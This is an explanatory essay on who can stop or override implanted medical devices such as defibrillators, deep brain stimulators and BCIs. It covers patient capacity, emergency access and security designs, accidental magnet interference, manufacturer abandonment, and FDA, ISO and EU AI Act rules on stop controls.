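The wearer of an implanted defibrillator has the right to stop its shocks, but has to find a clinician who will agree to turn them off for good. This requires the manufacturer's own programming device, which the clinician has. A magnet suspends the shocks only while it stays in place.

Standing, Thomson and colleagues (2021), in *‘You can’t start a car when there’s no petrol left’*, interviewed 80 patients, bereaved relatives and clinicians in England, and some had met resistance to turning off an ICD. One man had declined to join the waiting list for a heart transplant and wanted his ICD turned off. He recalled his cardiologist telling him "you'll basically drop down dead as soon as I switch it off". This was wrong, because turning off the shocks doesn't stop the heart. Another patient had told a heart failure nurse that he wanted the device off, but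 the cardiologist doubted that it was time and asked the patient's wife to decide on the spot. She said no, and staff didn't turn the device off until hours before he died.

Only two of the patients interviewed had had their ICD turned off, so the study can't show how common such resistance is. Neglect may be a bigger problem than refusal, since cardiologists, nurses, device technicians and palliative care staff all thought they might have a part in raising the subject, but no group had clear responsibility for it. al Jaff and colleagues cite a European study in which only 25% of patients knew, when they received their ICD, that clinicians could turn off the shocks near the end of life. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* adds that patients, families and staff find the decision hard because they associate the device with survival.

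This can improve at little cost. Stoevelaar and colleagues describe a British hospital programme of talks, emails, posters and checklists for staff. Deactivation rose from none to 54%, and none of the 13 patients studied had painful shocks in their last month of life, though the sample is very small.

### The man who had to choose while his stimulator was off

Unlike an ICD, a brain stimulator can alter its wearer's judgement. Leentjens and colleagues described the best-known case in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became manic under DBS, and medication didn't control the mania. With the stimulator on, he could move, but his doctors didn't think he could give consent. With it off, he could make decisions but had disabling symptoms.

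*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a man whose doctors discussed the options with him while his stimulator was off. He decided to have the stimulation turned back on and went to live in a psychiatric hospital.

Ethicists disagree about what kind of problem this is. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, contrasts two readings. Walter Glannon sees a paradox of autonomy, because the man used his capacity to decide in order to give it up. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more like himself with the stimulator on. Richter objects that this is speculation, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation rather than on anything the man said.

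People give up their capacity to decide whenever they accept a general anaesthetic, but an anaesthetic wears off, whereas the man's mania would last as long as the stimulation did. His doctors would therefore have to decide how to respond to his later requests. If he asked them to turn the stimulator off, they could safely agree, because he would regain his capacity to decide and could then confirm the request or change his mind. If he asked for more stimulation, they would have good reason to refuse. If he asked for nothing, they might never learn that he regretted his choice unless they switched the stimulator off from time to time and asked him again.

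This way of testing a stop request doesn't work for everyone. Someone whose implant relieves severe depression or frequent seizures may be less able to decide after it stops. Some people also can't safely leave the stimulator off for long because of the risk of withdrawal.

### Asking the same question twice

Meier and D'Sa want doctors to make routine use of their ability to switch deep brain stimulation on and off. They distinguish threshold effects, which change whether someone has the capacity to make a decision, from supra-threshold effects, which change what a capable person chooses.

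The law of England and Wales, for example, presumes that people can make their own decisions. If someone questions a person's capacity, the test is whether that person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at a time, so someone may be able to consent to a blood test but not to brain surgery.

If a patient with DBS fails the test, Meier and D'Sa propose changing the stimulator's state at least once and testing again. If the patient passes, the doctor should offer to repeat the question in the other state, after a wait of up to a few hours for the effects of stimulation to wear off. If both answers agree, nothing more is necessary.

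Meier and D'Sa use an invented patient, Ruth, to show how a wearer's wishes can differ with stimulation on and off. Ruth has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Stimulation helps her to move but lowers her mood. With it on, she chooses a simpler operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a major operation to remove the cancer. She has decision-making capacity in both states. Meier and D'Sa discuss five ways to proceed.

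| Which preference counts | Ruth's treatment | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The one from her usual state, with stimulation on | Simpler operation | Her stimulation may change later |
| The latest | Major operation | The result depends on the order of the appointments |
| The earliest | Simpler operation | She has had the least time to think, and the law favours later decisions |
| The one she reaches after reviewing her recorded reasons | Unknown | She always reviews them in one state or the other |
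| One she holds in both states, after surgeons revise the options | A new plan | There may be no such plan |

Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one approach over the others, because that would require deciding what makes a preference authentic. They point out that the preference without stimulation isn't automatically the true one, since an implant can become part of who someone is. This seems right, so asking the wearer twice can reveal a conflict but can't always resolve it.

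The method is harder to apply when the decision concerns the stimulator itself, because Ruth's usual state can hardly settle what that state should be. Revising the options looks more promising. For instance, a low voltage suited the patient mentioned earlier who was manic on full stimulation and went into withdrawal without it. With an adaptive device, the wearer might accept a narrower range as a compromise in either state.

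Meier and D'Sa add that a doctor can't insist that a capable patient switch the stimulator off before a decision counts, and that having an implant is not in itself a reason to doubt someone's capacity. They consider the method less suitable for psychiatric implants, which are the most likely to raise questions about capacity, because switching them off may cause extreme distress or put someone in danger.

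### Three views of who decides

One view is that the wearer's veto is a right. Lavazza (2018), in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, argues that nobody may read, spread or alter a person's mental states or brain data without consent, and that neural implants should be able to detect and stop unauthorised interference. Lavazza is mainly concerned with intruders, but the principle also covers a clinician who keeps a stimulator running against the wearer's will. The principle is less helpful when people disagree about whether the wearer is able to give or withdraw consent.

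A second view is that clinicians may set limits while the wearer's capacity is in doubt. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, some researchers were reluctant to let people with obsessive-compulsive disorder adjust stimulation of the brain's reward system, in case they overused it. One approved of a design in which patients could turn the device on and off but not change the strength of stimulation. This design prevents wearers from increasing the stimulation but leaves them free to stop it. Limiting the off switch would need a much stronger justification.

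Doctors also need to avoid presuming that patients lack capacity just because they reject medical advice. Lampert and colleagues warn against this, though they accept that decisions with more serious consequences require stronger proof of capacity.

On the third view, the wearer signs an agreement while well, and it binds them later. A capable person can always change an earlier decision, as Meier and D'Sa note, so the agreement can have legal force only while the wearer lacks capacity. Richter thinks it could help in an untreatable manic state. But if stimulation "only" changed someone's personality, Richter thinks removing the implant against their present wishes would be too intrusive, even if they had asked for removal beforehand.

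People may also misjudge what they will want. In focus groups Stoevelaar and colleagues held with 41 ICD patients, some patients hesitated to write down their wishes because they thought they might feel differently when the time came.

### A device that stops seizures

Suppose an implant detects the start of a seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, compare two versions. One acts without telling the wearer. The other also shows her the risk of a seizure as a traffic light, so that she can get off her bike or come down from a ladder if it turns yellow or red. The light gives her more control, but it also makes her responsible for acting on it. The paper cites interviews suggesting that people with epilepsy accept such systems more readily if they don't disrupt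 daily routines, so some may prefer the version without warnings.

The case for a full veto is strong between seizures, when the wearer can think clearly and may reasonably prefer a few more seizures to the side effects of stimulation. If other people would be at risk, the authorities can stop her from driving without forcing her to keep the implant on.

A veto makes less sense during a seizure, when the wearer may be unconscious or confused and may press the off button without intending to. No clinician can assess her capacity in those few seconds, so any limit on the veto has to be a rule in the device that she has agreed to beforehand. An advance agreement works well here because she knows what a seizure is like, the confusion passes, and she can change the agreement the next day.

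The device may detect a seizure that isn't happening, so it would be safer for it to obey every stop but treat one given during a suspected seizure as temporary. It could resume after an hour, say, unless the wearer confirmed the stop once she was alert. An accidental press would then leave her unprotected for at most an hour, and she could still end unpleasant stimulation at once.

### A device that dulls grief

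Richter discusses a thought experiment by Schönau and colleagues about a woman called Cora, whose implant monitors her brain activity and stimulates her brain to treat depression. At a funeral, she would expect to feel sad. The implant has no information about the occasion, so it may well reduce her grief as if it were a symptom. Richter would like the device to ask her before it stimulates, but concedes that this would be impractical several times a day.

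Cora has every right to a veto, because grief does not take away her capacity to decide. But she may not use it. If the stimulation works, she may feel fine at the graveside and be disturbed by that only weeks later. She therefore needs to be able to schedule a pause for the funeral in advance. She also needs a suitable fallback, since constant stimulation at her usual level might dull her grief as much as adaptive stimulation does.

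A clinician who refused the pause would be deciding how much Cora should mourn. The clinician has better reason to worry about how long the pause lasts. If the device has been off for three weeks and she is still very low, she and her doctor may be unable to tell grief from returning depression, and a depressed person may not ask for help.

A mild advance agreement could deal with this. For example, the pause might end after three days unless Cora renewed it, and a friend or nurse might call her if she renewed it twice. An agreement that kept the device on even when she asked to turn it off would be much harder to defend, because she would have signed it without knowing whose funeral would make her want it off.

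A device could also make the opposite mistake. One researcher in *Researcher Perspectives* worried that a device might mistake a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania, a mild form of mania, and leave them depressed or with worse obsessive symptoms. A wearer would need the same kind of planned pause for a wedding.

### What patients want

Few wearers have taken part in this argument. In a study by Merner and colleagues, Parkinson's patients came to want less control over their stimulation after surgery, which suggests that ethicists may overestimate how much people want to manage a device. Patients who gained the most control over their lives tended to lose the most interest in controlling the stimulator, though the link was modest (a correlation of −0.31). Neither change was related to how much their movement had improved.

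Many patients wanted a partnership with the clinical team. Before surgery, 46% gave reasons for sharing control, as did 33% three months after surgery and 49% at six months. One patient said that the programmer knew the technology "but she doesn't know how I feel". Another didn't want "someone else having a remote".

Merner and colleagues defined "no control" as none beyond the on/off switch, so the patients were willing to leave the settings to experts while they could still turn the device off. These findings don't show that people would give up the switch itself. Most of the patients were white men with a movement disorder, so the results may not apply to others.

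Evidence about psychiatric implants is limited. Merner and colleagues describe a very small study by Klein and colleagues of people who had received DBS for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, with eight people in focus groups and seven in individual interviews. Most would not have been comfortable with sole or primary control and preferred the clinical team to choose the settings.

ICD patients differ widely about when they would want the shocks turned off. Most in Stoevelaar and colleagues' focus groups could imagine choosing this one day. One feared shocks more than death, while another would want them even when dying. Some called the device an "angel" or a "guard dog". No default will suit all of them, so someone has to ask each patient what they want.

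Of the 23 researchers interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives*, 74% were concerned about informed consent for adaptive DBS. One wondered how a patient could consent to a treatment that changes from moment to moment. Another suggested that the device should announce a change so that the patient could override it. That could work only for slow changes. One researcher thought concerns about control were much smaller in trials where patients could switch from adaptive to conventional stimulation whenever they liked.

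They were also uneasy about giving doctors too much power. One imagined a button that would let a doctor turn down a patient's stimulation remotely in an emergency, but was troubled that the doctor would then be controlling the patient. Another wanted doctors to need the patient's permission each time they used their access. That would protect the patient from interference, but block help for someone too confused to give permission, unless they had agreed to an exception beforehand.

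### The missing rules

In 2016 Kellmeyer and colleagues wrote that criteria for when a person should be able to override a medical device, and when the device should override the person, "remain to be developed". Richter still quoted this as an open problem in September 2026.

Richter has since proposed that a device may choose between goals on a patient's behalf if this preserves or increases the patient's autonomy, and if the patient can understand, assess, challenge or interrupt what it does. This principle is reasonable for someone with a clear mind, but it doesn't settle the case of the manic man in the psychiatric hospital, who might have been able to interrupt the stimulation but not assess it. Meier and D'Sa offer a procedure for finding out what such a patient wants in each state, but no rule for choosing between the answers.

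For capable patients, the ICD statements already provide most of what is needed, and the same reasoning should apply to a brain implant. What is missing is a rule for wearers whose capacity is in doubt. A usable rule would have to name who may override the wearer, require evidence about the wearer's capacity to make the particular decision, and limit how long the override lasts. In the Dutch case, it would also have to set a date for switching the stimulator off and asking the man again, if he could tolerate having it off.

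## Who else can reach the controls, and what if they fail or are misused?

A rule about who may override the wearer does little good if other people can reach the controls anyway. An ambulance crew can use a magnet, a partner can pick up the handset, a clinic may connect over the internet, and the manufacturer can stop repairing the device. Some of these people may need to stop the device when the wearer can't. Others may stop it by accident or against the wearer's wishes.

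### Letting in the ambulance crew

Before an emergency operation on someone with an implanted defibrillator (ICD), staff need to turn off its shocks, because it might otherwise fire during surgery. The patient may be unconscious and far from their usual clinic, so people who have never met them need access within minutes. But if any hospital's equipment can connect to the implant, a stranger who gets hold of that equipment can connect too. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) found in *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* that security and safety goals can be incompatible, so designers have to compromise.

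*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) describes several compromises. In the simplest, staff hold a piece of equipment against the patient's body to set up a temporary key, so nobody can connect from across the room. In another, the patient carries a password on a bracelet or as a tattooed barcode. A third uses a wristband that blocks unknown programmers until someone takes it off, after which any programmer can connect. The implant could also open access by itself when it detects signs of an emergency, such as an abnormal heart rhythm.

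A lost password locks everyone out, while a lost wristband lets everyone in. Say that one wearer in five will need emergency access at some point, and that the bracelet is missing in one emergency out of ten. (The figures are invented.) Then

0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

of wearers will have an implant that the emergency staff can't reach. If a lockout and a malicious connection do equal harm, the wristband is the better choice unless more than 2% of wearers come to harm through open access. For most people a medical emergency is far more likely than an attack, which favors designs that fail open.

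### What patients and clinicians accept

Denning and colleagues showed mock-ups to patients with pacemakers or ICDs, 11 of whom gave usable ratings. For *CPS* (2014), Denning, Kramer and colleagues later asked 24 people who work with these implants, mostly clinicians, about similar designs.

| Design | If it fails or is missing | Patients: liked / disliked | Professionals: liked / disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
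| Equipment held against the body | No access | 3 / 0 | 9 / 6 |
| Password on a bracelet | No access | 0 / 3 | 7 / 11 |
| Password in a tattoo visible under UV light | No access | 2 / 3 | 4 / 13 |
| Temporary password from a central database | No access | Not shown | 9 / 5 |
| Wristband with a magnet alarm and emergency call | Open access | 5 / 3 | 14 / 4 |
| Implant that detects emergencies | Either | 3 / 2 | 9 / 10 |

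None of the patients liked a wristband without the alarm and emergency call, so people seem to tolerate a security device more readily if it is also useful to them in other ways. Some disliked any visible sign of their condition. One Jewish patient associated an arm tattoo with concentration camps, an objection that would not show up in a purely technical comparison.

Some patients reacted strongly to the implant that detects emergencies because it would open access without telling them. Professionals doubted that it would recognise an emergency, since current devices sometimes misread heart rhythms.

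Ten of the 12 patients who answered disagreed that tampering concerned them, and one said, "Anybody that wants to get to me that bad, be my guest". But seven of nine thought that future implants should have protection. These opinions about mock-ups came from a few older people, so they can't show what anyone would wear for years.

Offering patients a choice between contact equipment and the safety wristband would please more of them. Seven of the 11 would have an option they liked, and all 11 would have one they didn't dislike. But an ambulance crew would then have to work out which system the patient had.

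Any of these designs can include an alert. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) lists user notifications among the protections for BCIs, so that the user can respond to an attack, for example by stopping use of the device. That response doesn't help someone who depends on the device or can't reach the switch, so their alert also needs to go to a person they trust.

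### Phones that act as magnets

The magnet response on most pacemakers and ICDs needs no password, so an ordinary phone can set it off. Lacour, Dang and colleagues held an iPhone 12 over the implants of 164 patients in Berlin and triggered the response in 30 of them, or 18.3% (*Magnetic field–induced interactions between phones containing magnets and cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, 2021). Nine of the 30 had ICDs, which stopped treating dangerous rhythms while the phone was there.

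The phone had to be almost touching the skin, with its back towards the implant. The response started at an average distance of 0.8 mm and a maximum of 4 mm, and could continue until the phone was 10 mm away. In *Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Magnetic Interference by the iPhone 12*, researchers held the same kind of phone over the clothes of 17 ICD patients, and none of the implants responded.

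Kamitani, Miyazaki and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of magnetic fields from tablets, laptops, smartphones, and household/leisure magnets*, tested 13 cardiac devices outside the body. Phones set off the magnet response at up to 11.3 mm, and tablets and laptops at up to 15 mm. Nothing they tested did so at 20 mm or more. The risk is probably greater for people with an implant in the abdomen, including many children, because tablets tend to rest there. Kamitani and colleagues cite a survey of 2,411 abdominal devices that found 31 unwanted magnet responses, 11 of them at school.

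Accidental suspensions of ICD treatment aren't especially rare. Nadeem, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators*, cite an estimate of 6.9% per patient-year from all environmental sources. A magnetic watch strap made one patient's ICD beep at night. But Nadeem and colleagues knew of no documented case of a phone or accessory causing harm by preventing treatment of a dangerous rhythm.

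The danger depends mostly on how long the magnet stays there. Take someone with a 5% chance each year of needing treatment from their ICD, spread evenly over time. If a phone suspends treatment for ten minutes, the chance that they need it in that time is

0.05 × 10 / 525,600 ≈ 1 in a million.

If they carry the phone over the implant for eight hours every day, and it suspends treatment throughout, the yearly chance of an untreated rhythm is

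0.05 × 8 / 24 ≈ 1.7%.

Clothing would usually keep the phone too far away for this, but the example shows why a habit matters more than a single mistake.

Official advice sets a wide safety margin between phones and implants. FDA's *Magnets in Cell Phones and Smart Watches May Affect Pacemakers* recommends keeping phones and watches at least 15 cm from an implant, although the agency considers the risk low. Apple's *About potential interference with medical devices* gives the same distance, or 30 cm while the phone is charging wirelessly. *High-Fidelity 3D Stray Magnetic Field Mapping of Smartphones to Address Safety Considerations*, which maps the field around an iPhone 13 Pro, suggests that 25 mm is enough and that the longer distances may cause needless worry. Its measurements support the shorter distance, at least for the phones tested. Keeping the phone out of a pocket over the implant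 would prevent most of the risk, and that rule is easier to follow than a distance.

In Maxwell's *Earbuds, Smart Pens May Inhibit Cardiac Devices if Carried Too Close*, Whitwam suggests that companies such as Apple might remove the magnets from their products, and argues that implant makers shouldn't have to require a stronger magnet. Requiring one would also make an implant harder to stop in an emergency.

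### One magnet, several results

A magnet's effect varies between ICDs. Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025), in *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, connected 15 ICDs to a heart simulator, checked them with a programmer and then applied a magnet. Eight stopped treating dangerous rhythms straight away. The other seven, all from the manufacturer Biotronik, kept treating them for another five to seven minutes. After eight hours, these seven started treating them again, with the magnet still in place.

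If a dying person has a magnet taped to their chest overnight because nobody could come to turn off the shocks, the shocks from one of these ICDs could return before morning. Kreimer and colleagues recommend that staff turn them off with a programmer within the eight hours. The time limit does protect someone who falls asleep with a tablet against the implant and doesn't know that this has stopped the shocks. The device can't distinguish between the two situations, so a better design might sound a warning before treatment resumes.

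An ICD's response to a magnet also depends on its settings. Nadeem and colleagues report that clinicians can program some ICDs not to respond to magnets at all. On some Boston Scientific models, a rarely used optional setting lets a magnet turn off treatment, which then stays off long after the magnet is removed. An emergency worker can't tell this by looking at the patient, so the wearer's medical card should describe how the device responds to a magnet.

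### A stimulator that would not start again

In July 2023 Abbott recalled a group of stimulators for pain and movement disorders because some wearers had turned off the therapy and couldn't turn it back on. FDA's *Abbott Medical Recalls Proclaim and Infinity IPGs* explains the fault. Before an MRI scan, the wearer uses an app on an iPhone or iPod to put the implant into MRI mode, which stops stimulation. After the scan, the same app restarts it. But the phone could lose its connection to the implant in the meantime, for instance if the phone's operating system updated or the wearer deleted the app.

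A clinician could then restart the therapy only with a programmer that was already paired with the implant and had kept its connection. Otherwise the wearer might need surgery to replace the stimulator. The recall covered 155,028 devices in the US, with 186 reported incidents, 73 injuries and no deaths. That is about one incident per 800 devices, but an incident could cause the withdrawal syndrome in someone with DBS.

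Abbott advised wearers to update the app before a scan, and not to delete the connection or lose the phone while the implant was in MRI mode. This leaves the wearer responsible for a weakness in the design. The pairing that helps to keep strangers out also locked out the wearer in this case. An implant could allow for a lost phone by leaving MRI mode automatically after a set time, or by letting any suitable hospital programmer restart it through contact with the body. The automatic restart would need a check that the wearer had left the scanner.

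### People who already have access

Denning and colleagues didn't try to protect patients from anyone with prolonged physical control over them. They reasoned that such a person has other ways to do harm, and that the patient would probably notice. This makes sense for an attack by a stranger, but not for a controlling partner or carer, who may want obedience more than injury and needs only a few seconds with the handset. A password doesn't protect the patient from a partner who knows it, and a partner can also take off the wristband.

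According to Cyber4Health's *Security of implantable medical devices with wireless connections*, patients and clinicians can now control some implants from a smartphone, either directly or over the internet. A partner who can unlock the phone may therefore be able to use the implant's controls too. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens, so the case for protecting the controls rests on how easily it could happen.

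López Bernal and colleagues include role-based privileges among the protections for BCIs. For a stimulator, this could mean that a carer may pause adaptation or restart the therapy, but only the wearer may fully stop the device remotely. Each person would have their own login, and the wearer could withdraw a carer's access without the carer's help. An ambulance crew could still use the contact method.

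A clinician who adjusts a stimulator over the internet can't see whether the wearer is driving or standing on a ladder, so the wearer should have to give permission beforehand and be able to end the session at any time. If the connection drops halfway through a change, the implant should return to the last settings the clinician confirmed.

Coercion is harder to prevent, because the wearer may give the command personally. A partner could threaten to leave unless the wearer turns a mood implant off, or keeps it on. An employer that supplies exoskeletons could discipline workers who lower the assistance level because it hurts. The device receives a valid command either way, so it can help only by giving the wearer some privacy, for example by not announcing every pause aloud. Clinic staff can do more by regularly seeing the wearer alone. They could also remove a partner's access themselves,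 so that the wearer doesn't have to take the blame.

Someone who can't move or speak is especially vulnerable, because a carer who connects their BCI each morning can silence them by not connecting it. The best protection is probably a second person who visits regularly and knows how to communicate with them without the device.

### What the wearer should be able to look up

After any unexplained stop, the wearer needs to know when it happened, which controller or magnet caused it, what the device did in response and when normal operation resumed. Many devices don't provide this information. Kamitani and colleagues note that some cardiac implants neither beep nor keep a record when a magnet affects them. Nadeem and colleagues add that an implant may not record a dangerous rhythm that occurs during the magnet response. Clinics can get some of the data only by asking the manufacturer's technical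 service. A person could therefore collapse while their ICD was suspended, and there might be no clear evidence of why.

The wearer should be able to read the record without asking the manufacturer, in a form they can use, such as speech for a blind person. The record should list remote sessions as well as the wearer's own commands. It can show only that a magnet was present, not who held it, but even that might have saved the man with the magnetic winter coat two months of searching.

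A detailed record also creates a risk, because a controlling partner, an employer or the police could read it and see every pause. In 2017 a judge in Ohio allowed prosecutors to use data from a man's pacemaker in an arson case against him. The wearer should therefore decide who else may read the record routinely. Nobody should be able to delete the record of commands they sent to someone else's device, since an abuser would have the most reason to do so.

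### When the company stops

Barbara Campbell had used an Argus II, a retinal implant that let her see patches of light and dark, for four years when the system shut down by itself. She was changing trains in the New York subway when she heard a few beeps and lost her artificial sight. Science Friday recounts the story from an IEEE Spectrum investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, whom Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* also quotes.

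Such a failure is much harder to fix once the manufacturer has stopped repairs. Second Sight, which made the Argus II, began to phase it out in 2019. More than 350 people had received one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. In March 2020 the company announced it was laying off 80 of its 108 employees. Healthcare Packaging's *Second Sight Leaves Patients with Obsolete Implants* reports that users could no longer get upgrades or repairs, and could either keep an obsolete implant or have it surgically removed. One user, Ross Doerr, said the company hadn't contacted its patients after it got into financial trouble, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*.

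The Argus II also relies on a camera in a pair of glasses and a small computer outside the body. A working implant can therefore become useless, without any command from the company, if an external part breaks and nobody makes replacements any more. Makers could reduce this risk by setting aside money and parts when the device is implanted, and by arranging for another firm to receive the designs and software if they close.

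### Losing a device the wearer wants to keep

NeuroVista developed an implant that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely. The company became insolvent in 2013. One participant in its trial, who had wanted to keep her implant, later said, "They took away that part of me". Okun, Marjenin and colleagues quote her in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* and report that other participants also felt betrayed. An off switch would not have helped her, because she wanted the device to stay on. Wearers do not fully control when a device stops if someone else can stop or remove it against their wishes.

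Okun and colleagues wanted to define when such a loss counts as abandonment. They searched the medical literature and found only seven relevant articles out of 734. In April 2024 their group, which included two people with implants, published a consensus definition with four parts. Any one of these failures is enough:

- The consent process doesn't explain what medical, technical and financial support will exist during and after a trial, or that there will be none.
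- Those responsible don't provide reasonable support until the end of the device's labelled lifetime.
- Nobody deals with an immediate need, such as an infection or reprogramming, and this may make the device unsafe or less effective.
- A trial fails, the consent process hadn't covered continued access to the device, and those in charge make no reasonable effort to help participants who benefit to keep it.

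A failed trial is not in itself abandonment. Researchers may have to end a trial because the device is unsafe or doesn't work. They should warn participants beforehand that this could happen, tell them when the trial ends, and direct them to other treatment.

The definition fits Second Sight's users fairly well if their implants were still within the labelled lifetime. After that, its second part no longer covers them, although a person who receives an implant at 30 may want it for another 50 years. The NeuroVista case is less clear. If a consent form states that the implant will be removed when the study ends, and the researchers make a reasonable effort to avoid this, removal may not count as abandonment, even if the participant strongly objects. The definition is mainly about support, so it needs a separate rule about removal. Surgeons need consent for the operation, but a participant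 may agree only because the alternative is an implant that doesn't work and that no one maintains. A fairer choice would include keeping the device, with paid support, if it works and is safe.

Some participants can't say what they want. *Ethical Considerations in Ending Exploratory Brain–Computer Interface Research Studies in Locked-in Syndrome* (2018) describes a man in a BCI study whose wife had given consent for him. The researchers read him questions several times but got no reliable answer. His wife thought he had answered yes to some of them with his eyes, but the researchers couldn't confirm this. In a case like his, whoever decides whether to end the study should at least have nothing to gain from continuing or stopping it. While participants can still communicate, researchers should ask them how they would want the study to end.

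Tu (2026) proposes that safety assessments of implanted BCIs follow each participant through to the end of use, and treats the loss of a function they may depend on as part of the safety record. A study that reported no infections or device faults would then still have to report that a participant who could speak through the implant in June could no longer do so in July.

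## What do laws and standards require?

Unless the law requires them, a maker can choose whether to give wearers a pause button, a tested fallback level and a readable record of every stop. Regulators in the US and Europe ask makers how automatic control ends and what happens next. But the people who wrote their rules mostly had in mind a device that detects its own fault or a professional who steps in, rather than a wearer who feels unwell and wants to stop the automatic control.

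### The FDA's advice on closed-loop devices

The most detailed text is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically control it by delivering or removing energy, drugs, liquids or gases. Most of its examples are hospital devices, such as anaesthetic machines and ventilators, but it also lists automated insulin pumps. It doesn't cover speech BCIs, because they don't regulate anything in the body.

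The table sets out the main recommendations about starting and ending automatic control, with an insulin pump as the example.

| Feature | What the FDA recommends | On an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance criteria | Automatic control starts only with enough information about the patient | The pump asks about any insulin the wearer has injected |
| Exit criteria | When automatic control ends, the user learns the state of the patient and the device | The screen shows recent glucose readings and the insulin still acting |
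| Fallback mode | The device detects unsafe conditions and lets the user take over safely | The sensor fails, and the pump returns to its preset rate but still accepts manual doses |
| Limits on output | Caps on the amount, the total over time and the speed of change | The pump can deliver only so much in several hours |
| Logging | A record of mode switches, user inputs and other events | The clinic can see when the wearer paused the algorithm |

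The limit on total output should include any output the body has not yet responded to. A pump that followed this advice would track the insulin still acting in the body. That insulin can make the first hours after a pause risky. A controller can also hide faults by compensating for them, as Bainbridge feared. To expose these faults, the FDA recommends that the device show how much it is delivering and warn the user if delivery stays at the maximum for longer than expected.

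Makers should also show that people can do what the design expects of them. If a fallback mode needs a response, the maker should consider how quickly the user can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. If the instructions rely on the user to notice danger and step in, the maker should supply test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX lacked such evidence. The FDA adds that simulations may not be enough, since some mistakes with automation appear only in real use. A convincing test of how users respond when a pump loses its sensor signal at 3 a.m. would involve people who are asleep rather than volunteers waiting for the alarm.

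### Where the advice runs out

The guidance defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it "stops operating due to detection of a fault". By that definition, a Percept isn't in a fallback mode when its wearer pauses adaptation, even though it could deliver exactly the same current after a fault. So a maker could test the fallback thoroughly for a broken sensor without testing what happens when a wearer pauses adaptation at the worst moment.

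The FDA recommends teaching users how to leave an automated mode, for instance when they think the therapy doesn't suit the situation. It also wants makers to check that users understand how the device enters and leaves each mode, so it evidently expects devices to have a manual way out. But the "user" may be a doctor, a nurse, a carer or the patient, and the maker decides which, so a device that only a clinician could take out of automatic mode would be consistent with this advice.

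The guidance has only one paragraph on implants, which says that parts of the guidance may apply to neurostimulators and pacemakers, but that these may need further considerations, such as the effects of long-term use. The lack of detail is a serious omission because a stimulator runs for years in someone's chest, whereas an anaesthetic machine runs for a few hours beside a trained professional. The guidance recommends checking performance over the expected duration of use, but it doesn't suggest how often to recheck a fallback level as the wearer's disease progresses.

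It also gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. A maker that uses a learned controller should describe the model, how it was trained and how well the training data represent the intended patients, and should discuss the testing plan with the agency. These steps are sensible, but they don't settle whether the controller may learn from the wearer's overrides or change the fallback level.

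None of this guidance is binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the law. The guidance probably still carries weight in practice, because US law requires makers to manage risks and validate their designs, and the FDA can refuse to approve an implant. A maker that ignores the guidance will still have to convince the FDA's reviewers some other way.

### Implanted BCIs

In 2021 the FDA published separate guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation. The agency treats turning the device on and off as one function of a programming module, and asks makers to describe the physician's and the patient's controls, "if available", so it doesn't assume that the patient has one. The FDA also notes that a BCI user at home may need a caretaker to attach the electrodes and start the system.

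Another recommendation, which could do more for wearers, is that makers look for hazards from single faults, so that the failure of any one component doesn't create an unacceptable risk. For a robotic arm, this is a good argument for a stop channel that doesn't depend on the decoder.

The FDA also suggests criteria for choosing trial participants, including the ability to communicate verbally or by typing on a computer. Researchers may propose different criteria. This one is reasonable because participants need to be able to report pain or withdraw, but trials that follow it will exclude some of the people for whom a stop control is hardest to build.

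### Technical standards

The FDA took its definition of a fallback mode from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing closed-loop controllers in medical equipment. According to the FDA, the standard also covers usability, alarms, logging and instructions for use. Its fallback mode begins with a fault, which is a limitation it shares with the guidance. The wider IEC 60601 series also excludes the implanted parts of active implants, which have their own series, ISO 14708.

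ISO 14708-3 is the part of the ISO 14708 series that covers neurostimulators. The FDA refers BCI makers to it for tests of the casing, the electrical output and heating during wireless power transfer. These tests can show that an implant survives a knock or delivers the right current, but not that a frightened wearer can find the pause button.

The rules on stopping are more explicit for robots. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 sets requirements for emergency and protective stops on personal care robots, including some that people wear to help them walk. It excludes robots that are medical devices, so it doesn't cover an exoskeleton sold as a treatment for paralysis.

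EU law may require some of these devices to have an emergency stop. Medical devices that are also machines have to meet the machinery rules where those are more specific than the medical device rules, and the machinery rules require an emergency stop unless it wouldn't reduce the risk. That exception matters for an exoskeleton, since cutting the power can make a standing wearer fall. A maker could satisfy the rule with a powered, controlled stop, but should have to explain why an immediate one would be worse.

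### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest to legally requiring a stop control on medical AI. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online edition of the amended text, requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to understand the system well enough to notice when something is wrong.

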